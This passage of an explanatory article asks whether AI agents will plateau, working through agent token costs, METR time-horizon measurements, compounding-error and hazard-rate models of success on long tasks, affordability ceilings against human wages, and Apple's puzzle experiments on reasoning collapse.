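# Will AI agents plateau? Limits set by cost, accuracy and task complexity

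## What a plateau in AI agents would mean

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model uses a tool, such as one that runs commands on a computer, then reads the output and decides what to do next, repeating this until it submits a result. Since 2019, the best agents have become able to finish much longer software tasks, and forecasters disagree about how long this trend can continue. One argument for a plateau is that long and complex tasks use more computing and fail more often, so at some point a finished task may cost more than it is worth. Judging that argument requires knowing where an agent's costs come from, how researchers measure the difficulty of a task, and which of at least three meanings of "plateau" is intended.

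### How an agent works through a task

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran coding agents on 500 bug reports from real software projects and followed one run round by round. In that run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It ran inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its loop.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools and the bug report. The model reads the prompt and responds with text. In the astropy run, the first output was a plan, and most later outputs were requests for an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A language model cannot run anything by itself, so the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record of the run. It then sends the whole record back, and the model rereads all of it before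 producing the next action. By round 10 the agent was reading the project's test file and writing a short script to reproduce the bug. In round 23 it ran tests and wrote another script to verify the fix, in round 28 it tested again and cleaned up its files, and in round 31 it submitted its work with a summary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where the loop ends once the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

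Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (what it writes). Output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time. Even so, input makes up most of an agent's bill because the agent rereads so much text.

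Suppose the prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each round adds 2,000 more. After 30 rounds the record holds 70,000 tokens, but the model has re-read about 1.1 million. Doubling the rounds to 60 raises the re-reading to about 4 million tokens, 3.6 times as much, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Developers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing the computation for text the model has already processed and charging less when it is read again. Cached reading with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, so the 1.1 million re-read tokens cost about 22 cents, against almost $9 at the full price. The number of re-read tokens still grows in the same way, though, and in the runs that Bai and colleagues priced, cached re-reading was the largest cost in every phase of the work.

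Each run has two limits, a context window and a token budget. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at one moment. When the record of the run approaches that size, the scaffold can replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction, and the agent can keep working. The token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt, counting tokens again each time the model rereads them. A budget can therefore be many times larger than the window. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave agents budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens in their main experiment and compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

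### Human task length and the time horizon

The number of tokens an agent uses is a poor measure of how hard a task was, since two models can use very different amounts on the same bug. Many researchers instead measure difficulty by human task length, the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human task length to measure what agents can do. The paper came from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems.

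The researchers began by timing people on a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person wouldn't dominate the figure. For 21 tasks they relied on estimates. Because they left out failed attempts, a task that most experts fail can look short if the few who succeed are quick.

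Next they ran each agent on each task about eight times and scored every run as a success or a failure. METR's current procedure uses six runs. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, against the logarithm of human task length. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the predicted probability of success and t is the human task length. The fit supplies the other two numbers for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction is exactly one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon: the human task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

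The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts success on about 36% of four-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. Predicted success declines gradually as tasks get longer.

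An agent's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts therefore helps only with the mixed group.

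The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. When agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that agents can do a day's work in any job, because METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. The people whose times set the scale were also new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Very long horizons are uncertain because the present set has too few long tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

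### The argument for a plateau

With these terms the argument from cost takes four steps:

1. Longer and more complex tasks need more tokens, so each attempt costs more.
2. The probability that an attempt succeeds falls as tasks get longer and more complex.
3. The cost per success therefore rises faster than the value of the finished task.
4. Beyond some point the agent is no longer worth its price, and the gains flatten.

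The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. Suppose an attempt at a one-hour task costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time, while an attempt at a 40-hour task costs $500 and succeeds 5% of the time. A success then costs $6.25 on the short task and $10,000 on the long one. A person at $100 an hour would charge $100 and $4,000. The person's price rises 40-fold and the agent's 1,600-fold, so the agent is far cheaper than the person on the short task but more than twice as expensive on the long one. These invented figures show how the first two premises compound. As METR (2026) notes in a survey of ability metrics, dividing by the probability gives the expected cost only if the attempts are independent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts worked. Retrying doesn't help on tasks that an agent fails every time.

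The second premise has good support, at least for software. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. Complexity had a separate effect, since among tasks of equal length, models did worse on "messier" ones, such as those where resources were limited or the environment kept changing. Support for the first premise is weaker. Bai and colleagues found that tasks experts rated as longer used more tokens on average, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, and about 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. A person could finish nearly all of their tasks within four hours, so these results are weak evidence about work that takes a week.

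The third step is the most open to challenge because it does not follow from the first two. Suppose a task 40 times as long costs only ten times as much to attempt, and success falls from 80% to 40%. Both premises hold, but the cost per success rises 20-fold while the value rises 40-fold, so the agent is more cost-effective on the long task than on the short one. Whether the third step holds therefore depends on how fast token use and failures grow with task length.

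In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, host Daniel Filan raised the possibility of models that can technically do a month of human work but cost more than hiring a person. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that in September 2025 METR was allowing about eight million tokens per attempt, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive.

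The first three steps describe one model at one set of prices, so they don't by themselves support the fourth, "the gains flatten", which sounds like a forecast about the coming years. A new model can need fewer tokens, fail less often or cost less per token, and any of these moves the point where the agent stops being worth its price.

Two other limits could cause a plateau independently of this argument. If a task needs more information at once than the context window can hold, the agent may lose track of it, however much money is available. If better agents require ever larger models, progress could slow when developers can no longer afford to train or run them.

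### Three kinds of plateau

A single-model plateau is the point beyond which more spending on one model barely improves its results. McFadyen and colleagues found a clear example on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where raising the token budget from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on average across six models. Where a plateau begins depends partly on the threshold a researcher picks. McFadyen and colleagues counted growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point.

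In a frontier plateau, the best models stop improving from one release to the next, or improve much more slowly. For example, three successive flagship models might score nearly the same, even with generous budgets. The latest releases do not look like this. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The newer model costs a fifth less per token.

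The affordability ceiling is the longest or hardest task an agent can do for no more than a person would cost. In the invented example above, the ceiling is between one hour and 40 hours of human work, even though the agent sometimes succeeds at the 40-hour task. The ceiling matters when it is well below what the agent could do regardless of cost.

Any one of these can hold without the other two. The SWE-Bench Pro results show a single-model plateau without a frontier plateau, because extra tokens barely improved a model's results, yet newer models solved a larger share of the tasks than older ones. A model can also stop improving while it is still far cheaper than a person, for example after using a few dollars' worth of tokens on a task that would cost hundreds of dollars to have a person do.

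Conversely, developers could just as well release several models in a row that are no better than the last, even though each one solves more tasks when given a larger budget. On TerminalBench, where agents work through a computer's command line, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still rising at the largest budget, 10 million tokens. If new models scored no higher than their predecessors there, users could still solve more tasks by spending more, and this might cost far less than a person's wage.

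In the remaining case, agents improve with each release and with more spending, but the hardest tasks they can do cost more than human labour. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that the frontier may be moving in this direction. An agent might then complete a month-long project for $50,000 that a person would do for $15,000. Agents would keep setting benchmark records, but companies would still hire people for such projects until the price came down.

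## Mathematical arguments: how errors and costs grow with task length

As tasks get longer, an agent's cost per success may rise faster than the value of its work, depending on how quickly failures and token use grow. Simple formulas give a first estimate of both growth rates. The best-known formula starts from the chance that an agent completes a long series of steps without a fatal mistake.

### Compounding errors

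Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one doesn't change the odds at another, and that any mistake ruins the task. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

S = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others, who applied it to the tokens a language model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a long output will almost certainly contain an error. Some people concluded that there is a hard limit on what such models can do.

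The same formula also has an optimistic reading. To find the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time, set p^n equal to 1/2 and solve for n:

n = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

When p is close to 1, the feasible length is approximately inversely proportional to the error rate, 1 − p. At 99% accuracy it is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times longer. For a weaker agent, the same gain from 90% to 90.9% lengthens the feasible task only from 6.6 steps to 7.3.

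Compounding errors therefore limit the length of task that an agent with a fixed error rate can complete, but later agents with lower error rates can complete longer tasks. Halving the error rate doubles the feasible length. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks would barely show this progress, since they would already be close to 100%.

### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person would need and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of it. The probability of success then halves over every stretch of length h:

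S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human task length and h is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, so h is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

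Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to any other success rate s gives the horizon for that rate, t = h × log2(1/s). For 80% success this is 0.32h, and for 99% it is 0.0145h. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 52 seconds.

Ord checked the model against the results of Kwa and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes. Across six agents, Ord judged that the half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve with one adjustable number instead of two, though he left a formal statistical comparison to later work. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord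 suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may have mixed people of different ability.

The optimistic reading also applies to this version, because halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate. Ord pointed out that this would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had both doubled about every seven months.

### Repaired mistakes and harder steps

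In both formulas, a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if its accuracy per step had risen from 99% to 99.9%.

Models have some ability to correct errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by planting errors in models' reasoning about mathematics problems. Every model corrected some of the errors, but all except R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably fix an error when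 the prompt attributes it to someone else, yet miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models could often have found the errors they missed.

Mistakes are also unevenly spread. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error and that the rest are nearly certain given what comes before them. If only five tokens in an output of 100 are risky and each has a 5% error rate, the output is right 77% of the time (0.95^5), and the average error rate per token is 0.25%. The success rate of longer outputs depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows. An output ten times as long would be right 60% of the time if it had twice as many key tokens, but only 8% of the time if it had ten times as many.

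Repair and uneven risk make long tasks easier than p^n implies, but other evidence suggests they can also be harder. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on chains of small operations, such as keeping account balances up to date. Of three candidate curves, p^n fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, whereas p^n assumes it stays constant. The decline was steeper when agents had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. DeepSeek-V3 completed 67% of eight-link chains. Squaring that figure predicts 45% for 16 links, but the model completed only 27%. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% to 13%, where the formula predicts 76%. All nine models were small or old by late 2026, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the exact success rates.

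Making a task longer can make its first steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 results right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 32 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models worked without tools on one artificial type of problem, but the result contradicts an assumption behind both formulas, that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs.

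Averages over several models can hide such declines. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models. Mean success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. The long tasks were about four times as long as the short ones, so p^n applied to the average predicts 34% success on them. But one of the ten models, Qwen3 30B, scored 22% on long tasks, below the 33% predicted from its short-task result. The average held up better partly because strong models keep succeeding at lengths where weak ones mostly fail.

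### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

Mixing tasks has the same effect as mixing models. The half-life model assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally hard for an agent and that chance alone decides which attempts succeed. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon don't fit these assumptions. Under the half-life model, GPT-5 has a 40% to 63% chance of success on each attempt at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so six attempts at one task should all succeed or all fail only 3% to 7% of the time. But as the previous section described, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third.

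Across many models and tasks, repeated runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks and called the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong". As Zhao notes, they found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

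This variation affects how a horizon applies to a particular job. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. METR's curve roughly describes the typical task. The expected success rate on a random task is lower, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Moss estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for random tasks.

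Differences in difficulty between tasks limit what retries can achieve. Suppose an agent always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. It succeeds on half of all first attempts, as would an agent with a 50% chance on every task. With five attempts per task, the second agent would solve 97% of tasks, while the first would solve 66% and could never exceed 67% with any number of attempts.

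### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

On long tasks, METR's agents did better than the half-life model predicts. One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

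S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

κ (kappa) sets how the failure rate changes over the course of a task. When κ equals 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When κ is below 1, the rate falls. At 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no lower.

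In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", where the hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the rate falls as a task goes on. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. With a falling rate, agents succeed more often on tasks beyond the 50% horizon than the half-life model predicts, and less often on short tasks. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon and κ of 0.6, predicted success on a 50-hour task rises from 3% to 16%, but the 99% horizon shrinks from nine minutes to 31 seconds.

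Zhao proved that the curve alone can't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its failure rate is constant within each task. It succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks (45% squared). It actually succeeds on 36%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easier tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao showed that whenever METR's logistic curve has a steepness β of 1 or less, some mixture of constant-rate tasks produces exactly the same curve. Even a rate that rises within each task can produce it.

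Repeated runs give a better test of whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs at a four-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run at an eight-hour task succeeds. If the rate rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than eight hours, and if the rate falls, it is longer. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear case of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, this held for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, which Zhao's own arithmetic experiment contradicts. Hamilton's κ is therefore a reasonable description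 of how success varies across METR's tasks, but it is weak evidence that agents grow more reliable as they work.

### The cost of a success

A cost model needs one more ingredient, the price of an attempt. Suppose it is proportional to task length, at c dollars per hour of human task length. One success takes 1/S attempts on average, which is 2^(t/h) under the half-life model, so the cost per success is

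C(t) = c × t × 2^(t/h)

A person paid w dollars an hour costs w × t. Dividing the first by the second gives the cost ratio, (c/w) × 2^(t/h), which doubles with every additional half-life of task length. Take an agent that costs $4 per hour of task length and has a half-life of ten hours, and a person who earns $120 an hour:

| Human task length | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
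|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | $4.29 | $120 |
| 10 hours | 50% | $80 | $1,200 |
| 20 hours | 25% | $320 | $2,400 |
| 50 hours | 3.1% | $6,400 | $6,000 |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | $409,600 | $12,000 |

The two costs are equal when 2^(t/h) = w/c. Here w/c is 30, so the affordability ceiling is 10 × log2(30), or about 49 hours. At that length the agent fails 29 times out of 30, but each attempt costs a thirtieth of the person's fee.

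In this model, a tenfold cut in the agent's price raises the ceiling by log2(10), or about 3.3, half-lives, to 82 hours. Doubling the half-life raises it to 98 hours, which would take a thirtyfold price cut to match. The model is the strongest mathematical form of the argument from cost, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the failure rate is constant. The table below shows the ceiling recalculated with Hamilton's curve and with METR's logistic curve, keeping the 50% horizon at ten hours. For the logistic curve, β is 0.86, as in the previous section's example.

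| Success curve | Success on a 50-hour task | Affordability ceiling | Ceiling after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3% | 49 hours | 82 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 16% | 142 hours | 335 hours |
| Logistic, β = 0.86 | 20% | about 500 hours | about 7,600 hours |

With the logistic curve, the cost per success grows roughly as a power of task length instead of exponentially, and price cuts are more effective than under the half-life model. The choice of curve changes the ceiling tenfold, and the existing data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the two curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent did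 slightly better than either. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so all the ceilings in the table lie beyond the measured range.

Even the horizon, which scales every figure in the table, is sensitive to small details. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower at all lengths. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

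Another difficulty is that 1/S gives the cost per success across a batch of tasks, which can differ greatly from the cost of finishing a particular task. In the example with half-lives of one hour and 16 hours, the agent succeeds on 36% of eight-hour tasks, so a user who tries many different tasks once each pays for 2.8 attempts per success. A user who insists on finishing every task needs an average of 1.4 attempts for each easy one and 256 for each hard one, or about 129 overall. An agent that is cheap for users who can hand the hard tasks to people can therefore be far too expensive for users who can't.

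### Splitting a task and checking the pieces

One way to reduce an exponential cost is to divide the task. Suppose someone splits the 50-hour task into five ten-hour pieces, checks each piece and repeats it until it is right before starting the next. Each piece costs $40 per attempt and takes two attempts on average, so the five together cost $400 instead of $6,400.

Splitting a task saves work only if each piece is checked. Without checks, five pieces in a row all succeed with probability (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, the same as the undivided task. With checks, a failure means redoing one piece instead of the whole project. If the failure rate falls during a task, splitting without checks lowers the chance of success, because each new agent starts again in the riskiest phase. *On economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that an agent with a 40-hour horizon and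 κ of 0.7 would finish a 160-hour plan 16% of the time, while ten such agents doing 16 hours each would all succeed only 2.6% of the time. Splitting with checks is still better in this case. By the post's figures, completing ten pieces with retries would take about 230 hours, compared with about 1,000 hours for repeating the whole plan until it works.

Zhao's arithmetic experiment offers limited support. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, along with the correct result of step 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task. However, restarting this way required someone to know the correct result of step 24.

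Checking the agent's work also costs money. Suppose a person takes a fifth of a task's length to check each attempt. In the example, the ten attempts at ten-hour pieces then need 20 hours of checking, which adds $2,400 to the agent's $400. The total is still less than half the $6,000 it costs to have a person do the task. If the task isn't divided, checking raises the cost of each attempt from $4 to $28 per hour of task length, which lowers the affordability ceiling from 49 hours to 21. Making the agent free would raise the ceiling only to 23 hours. Software often comes with automatic tests that make checking far cheaper, which is one reason to expect higher ceilings in programming than in work that needs human judgement.

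Many long tasks are also hard to divide. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so nobody can specify the later steps until the earlier ones are done.

### A published estimate of the ceiling

The forum post puts realistic prices into these formulas. The original back-of-the-envelope calculation used Ord's half-life model and was revised after Ord pointed to Hamilton's results. In the revised version, an agent takes 80 steps per hour of task length at $0.22 a step, or $17.60 an hour. It has a 50% horizon of five hours and competes with a person who costs $150 an hour.

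With a constant failure rate, the agent's cost passes the person's at about 16 hours. The agent costs $180,000 per success on a 40-hour task and $92 million on an 80-hour task, while a person would charge $6,000 and $12,000. With κ at 0.7, the costs meet at about 24 hours, and the agent costs about $14,000 and $176,000 per success on the same two tasks. The ceiling is only eight hours higher, but the agent's cost for a 40-hour task falls from 30 times the person's to roughly twice.

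The post then adds the cost of a person who spends a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt. Review costs $30 per hour of task length, more than the agent itself. The price of a successful 40-hour task rises to about $37,000, 63% of it for review. Even if the agent were free, it would need a horizon of at least 12 hours to be worth using on a 40-hour task.

In a comment on the first version, reprinted in the revised post, Ord agreed with the main conclusion that users can't cost-effectively give agents tasks much longer than their 50% horizon, even with many attempts. He also agreed that falling prices won't change this unless horizons keep growing. But he thought Hamilton was probably right about the failure rate, which would make repeated attempts somewhat more practical, and he suggested that the cost of human checking might become the main constraint. On long tasks, the Weibull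 curve declines faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential, so Ord was wrong to describe it as a power law. Of the three curves above, only the logistic has a power-law tail.

Two of the post's inputs are weak. The first is the five-hour horizon, which was soon out of date. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. With that horizon and the same price per step, the costs meet at 37 hours under a constant failure rate and at 60 hours with κ at 0.7. The second is κ, which the post treats as a fixed property of current AI designs, arguing that agents can't learn from experience during a task. It concludes that agents won't complete half of month-long plans until January 2029. Hamilton had warned that the data on κ were limited. If κ mainly reflects the mix of tasks in METR's collection, as Zhao's analysis allows, it is weak evidence about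 the design of the agents.

### Why re-reading grows with the square of the number of rounds

All of these calculations assume that an attempt twice as long costs twice as much. Re-reading gives a reason to expect a steeper rise, because the model goes through the whole record again in every round. If each round adds k tokens, the model reads k tokens in the first round, 2k in the second and nk in the nth. The total is

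k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2

An agent that adds k tokens to its record each round and rereads the whole record every time reads about kn²/2 tokens over n rounds when n is large. With 2,000 tokens per round, it reads 10 million tokens over 100 rounds and a billion over 1,000 rounds, although the record is only ten times longer. The fixed instructions at the start add tokens only in proportion to n.

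If re-reading were the whole cost of an attempt, the affordability ceiling would be lower. Suppose the agent in the worked example still costs $40 per attempt at a ten-hour task, but its cost per attempt grows with the square of task length. With a constant failure rate, the ceiling is then about 32 hours instead of 49.

Caching lowers the price of re-reading, but the cost of re-reading still grows with the square of the number of rounds. At the prices given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, cached input costs a fortieth as much as new input. Over 100 rounds of 2,000 tokens each, the new text costs $1.60 and the cached re-reading about $2. Over 1,000 rounds, the new text costs $16 and the re-reading $200. Re-reading starts to cost more than the new text after about 80 rounds, which is twice the ratio of the prices. Below that point, caching makes the total cost of reading nearly proportional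 to the number of rounds, and well above it the total grows roughly with the square.

Once compaction begins, the cost of reading grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, so the quadratic formula is more accurate for runs that fit inside one context window than for very long ones. If the scaffold replaces the record with a 10,000-token summary whenever the record reaches 130,000 tokens, the model reads about 70,000 tokens per round on average. Over a thousand rounds, it reads about 70 million tokens instead of a billion, and the cached cost falls from $200 to about $14. Writing the summaries adds roughly $7.

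The saving may reduce accuracy, because a summary can leave out something the agent needs later. Mittal tested a related method, in which models saw only the recent part of the record plus a short note of the current state. The odds of success fell by about 50% with each doubling of task length, compared with 36% when models saw the full record. The method was cruder than a summary that a strong model writes for itself, and the models were weak. Under the cost formula, though, compaction can make very long tasks more expensive if it shortens the half-life. The factor by which it cuts the cost of reading grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, while the factor by which it raises the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length.

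## Controlled experiments on task length and complexity

METR's tasks differ in kind as well as in length, so its data can't show what happens when length alone changes. Researchers come closer to testing this in controlled experiments, where they choose one kind of task, often a puzzle, and make it longer or more complex while keeping the rules the same. Most of these experiments used 2025 models without tools, so they are better evidence about why models fail on long tasks than about how long a task current agents can finish.

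### Apple's puzzles

In the best-known experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave models four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and in Blocks World, the player restacks blocks.

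The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. For comparison, they ran DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained even one wrong move.

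On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

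As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but they wrote less near the size where accuracy collapsed. The drop in reasoning length was largest for o3-mini. Most attempts were still well below the token limit, so raising it would probably have helped these models little.

Compounding errors can explain much of the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

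| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model is equally reliable throughout, although its performance seems to break down suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. Other results don't fit a constant error rate, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, described in the previous section, a longer task similarly made the early steps harder.

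The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across different types of puzzle. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle that needs 11, usually making an error by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

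*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. One of its objections was clearly correct. Apple had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Apple's revised paper omits these puzzles. The main River Crossing result still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

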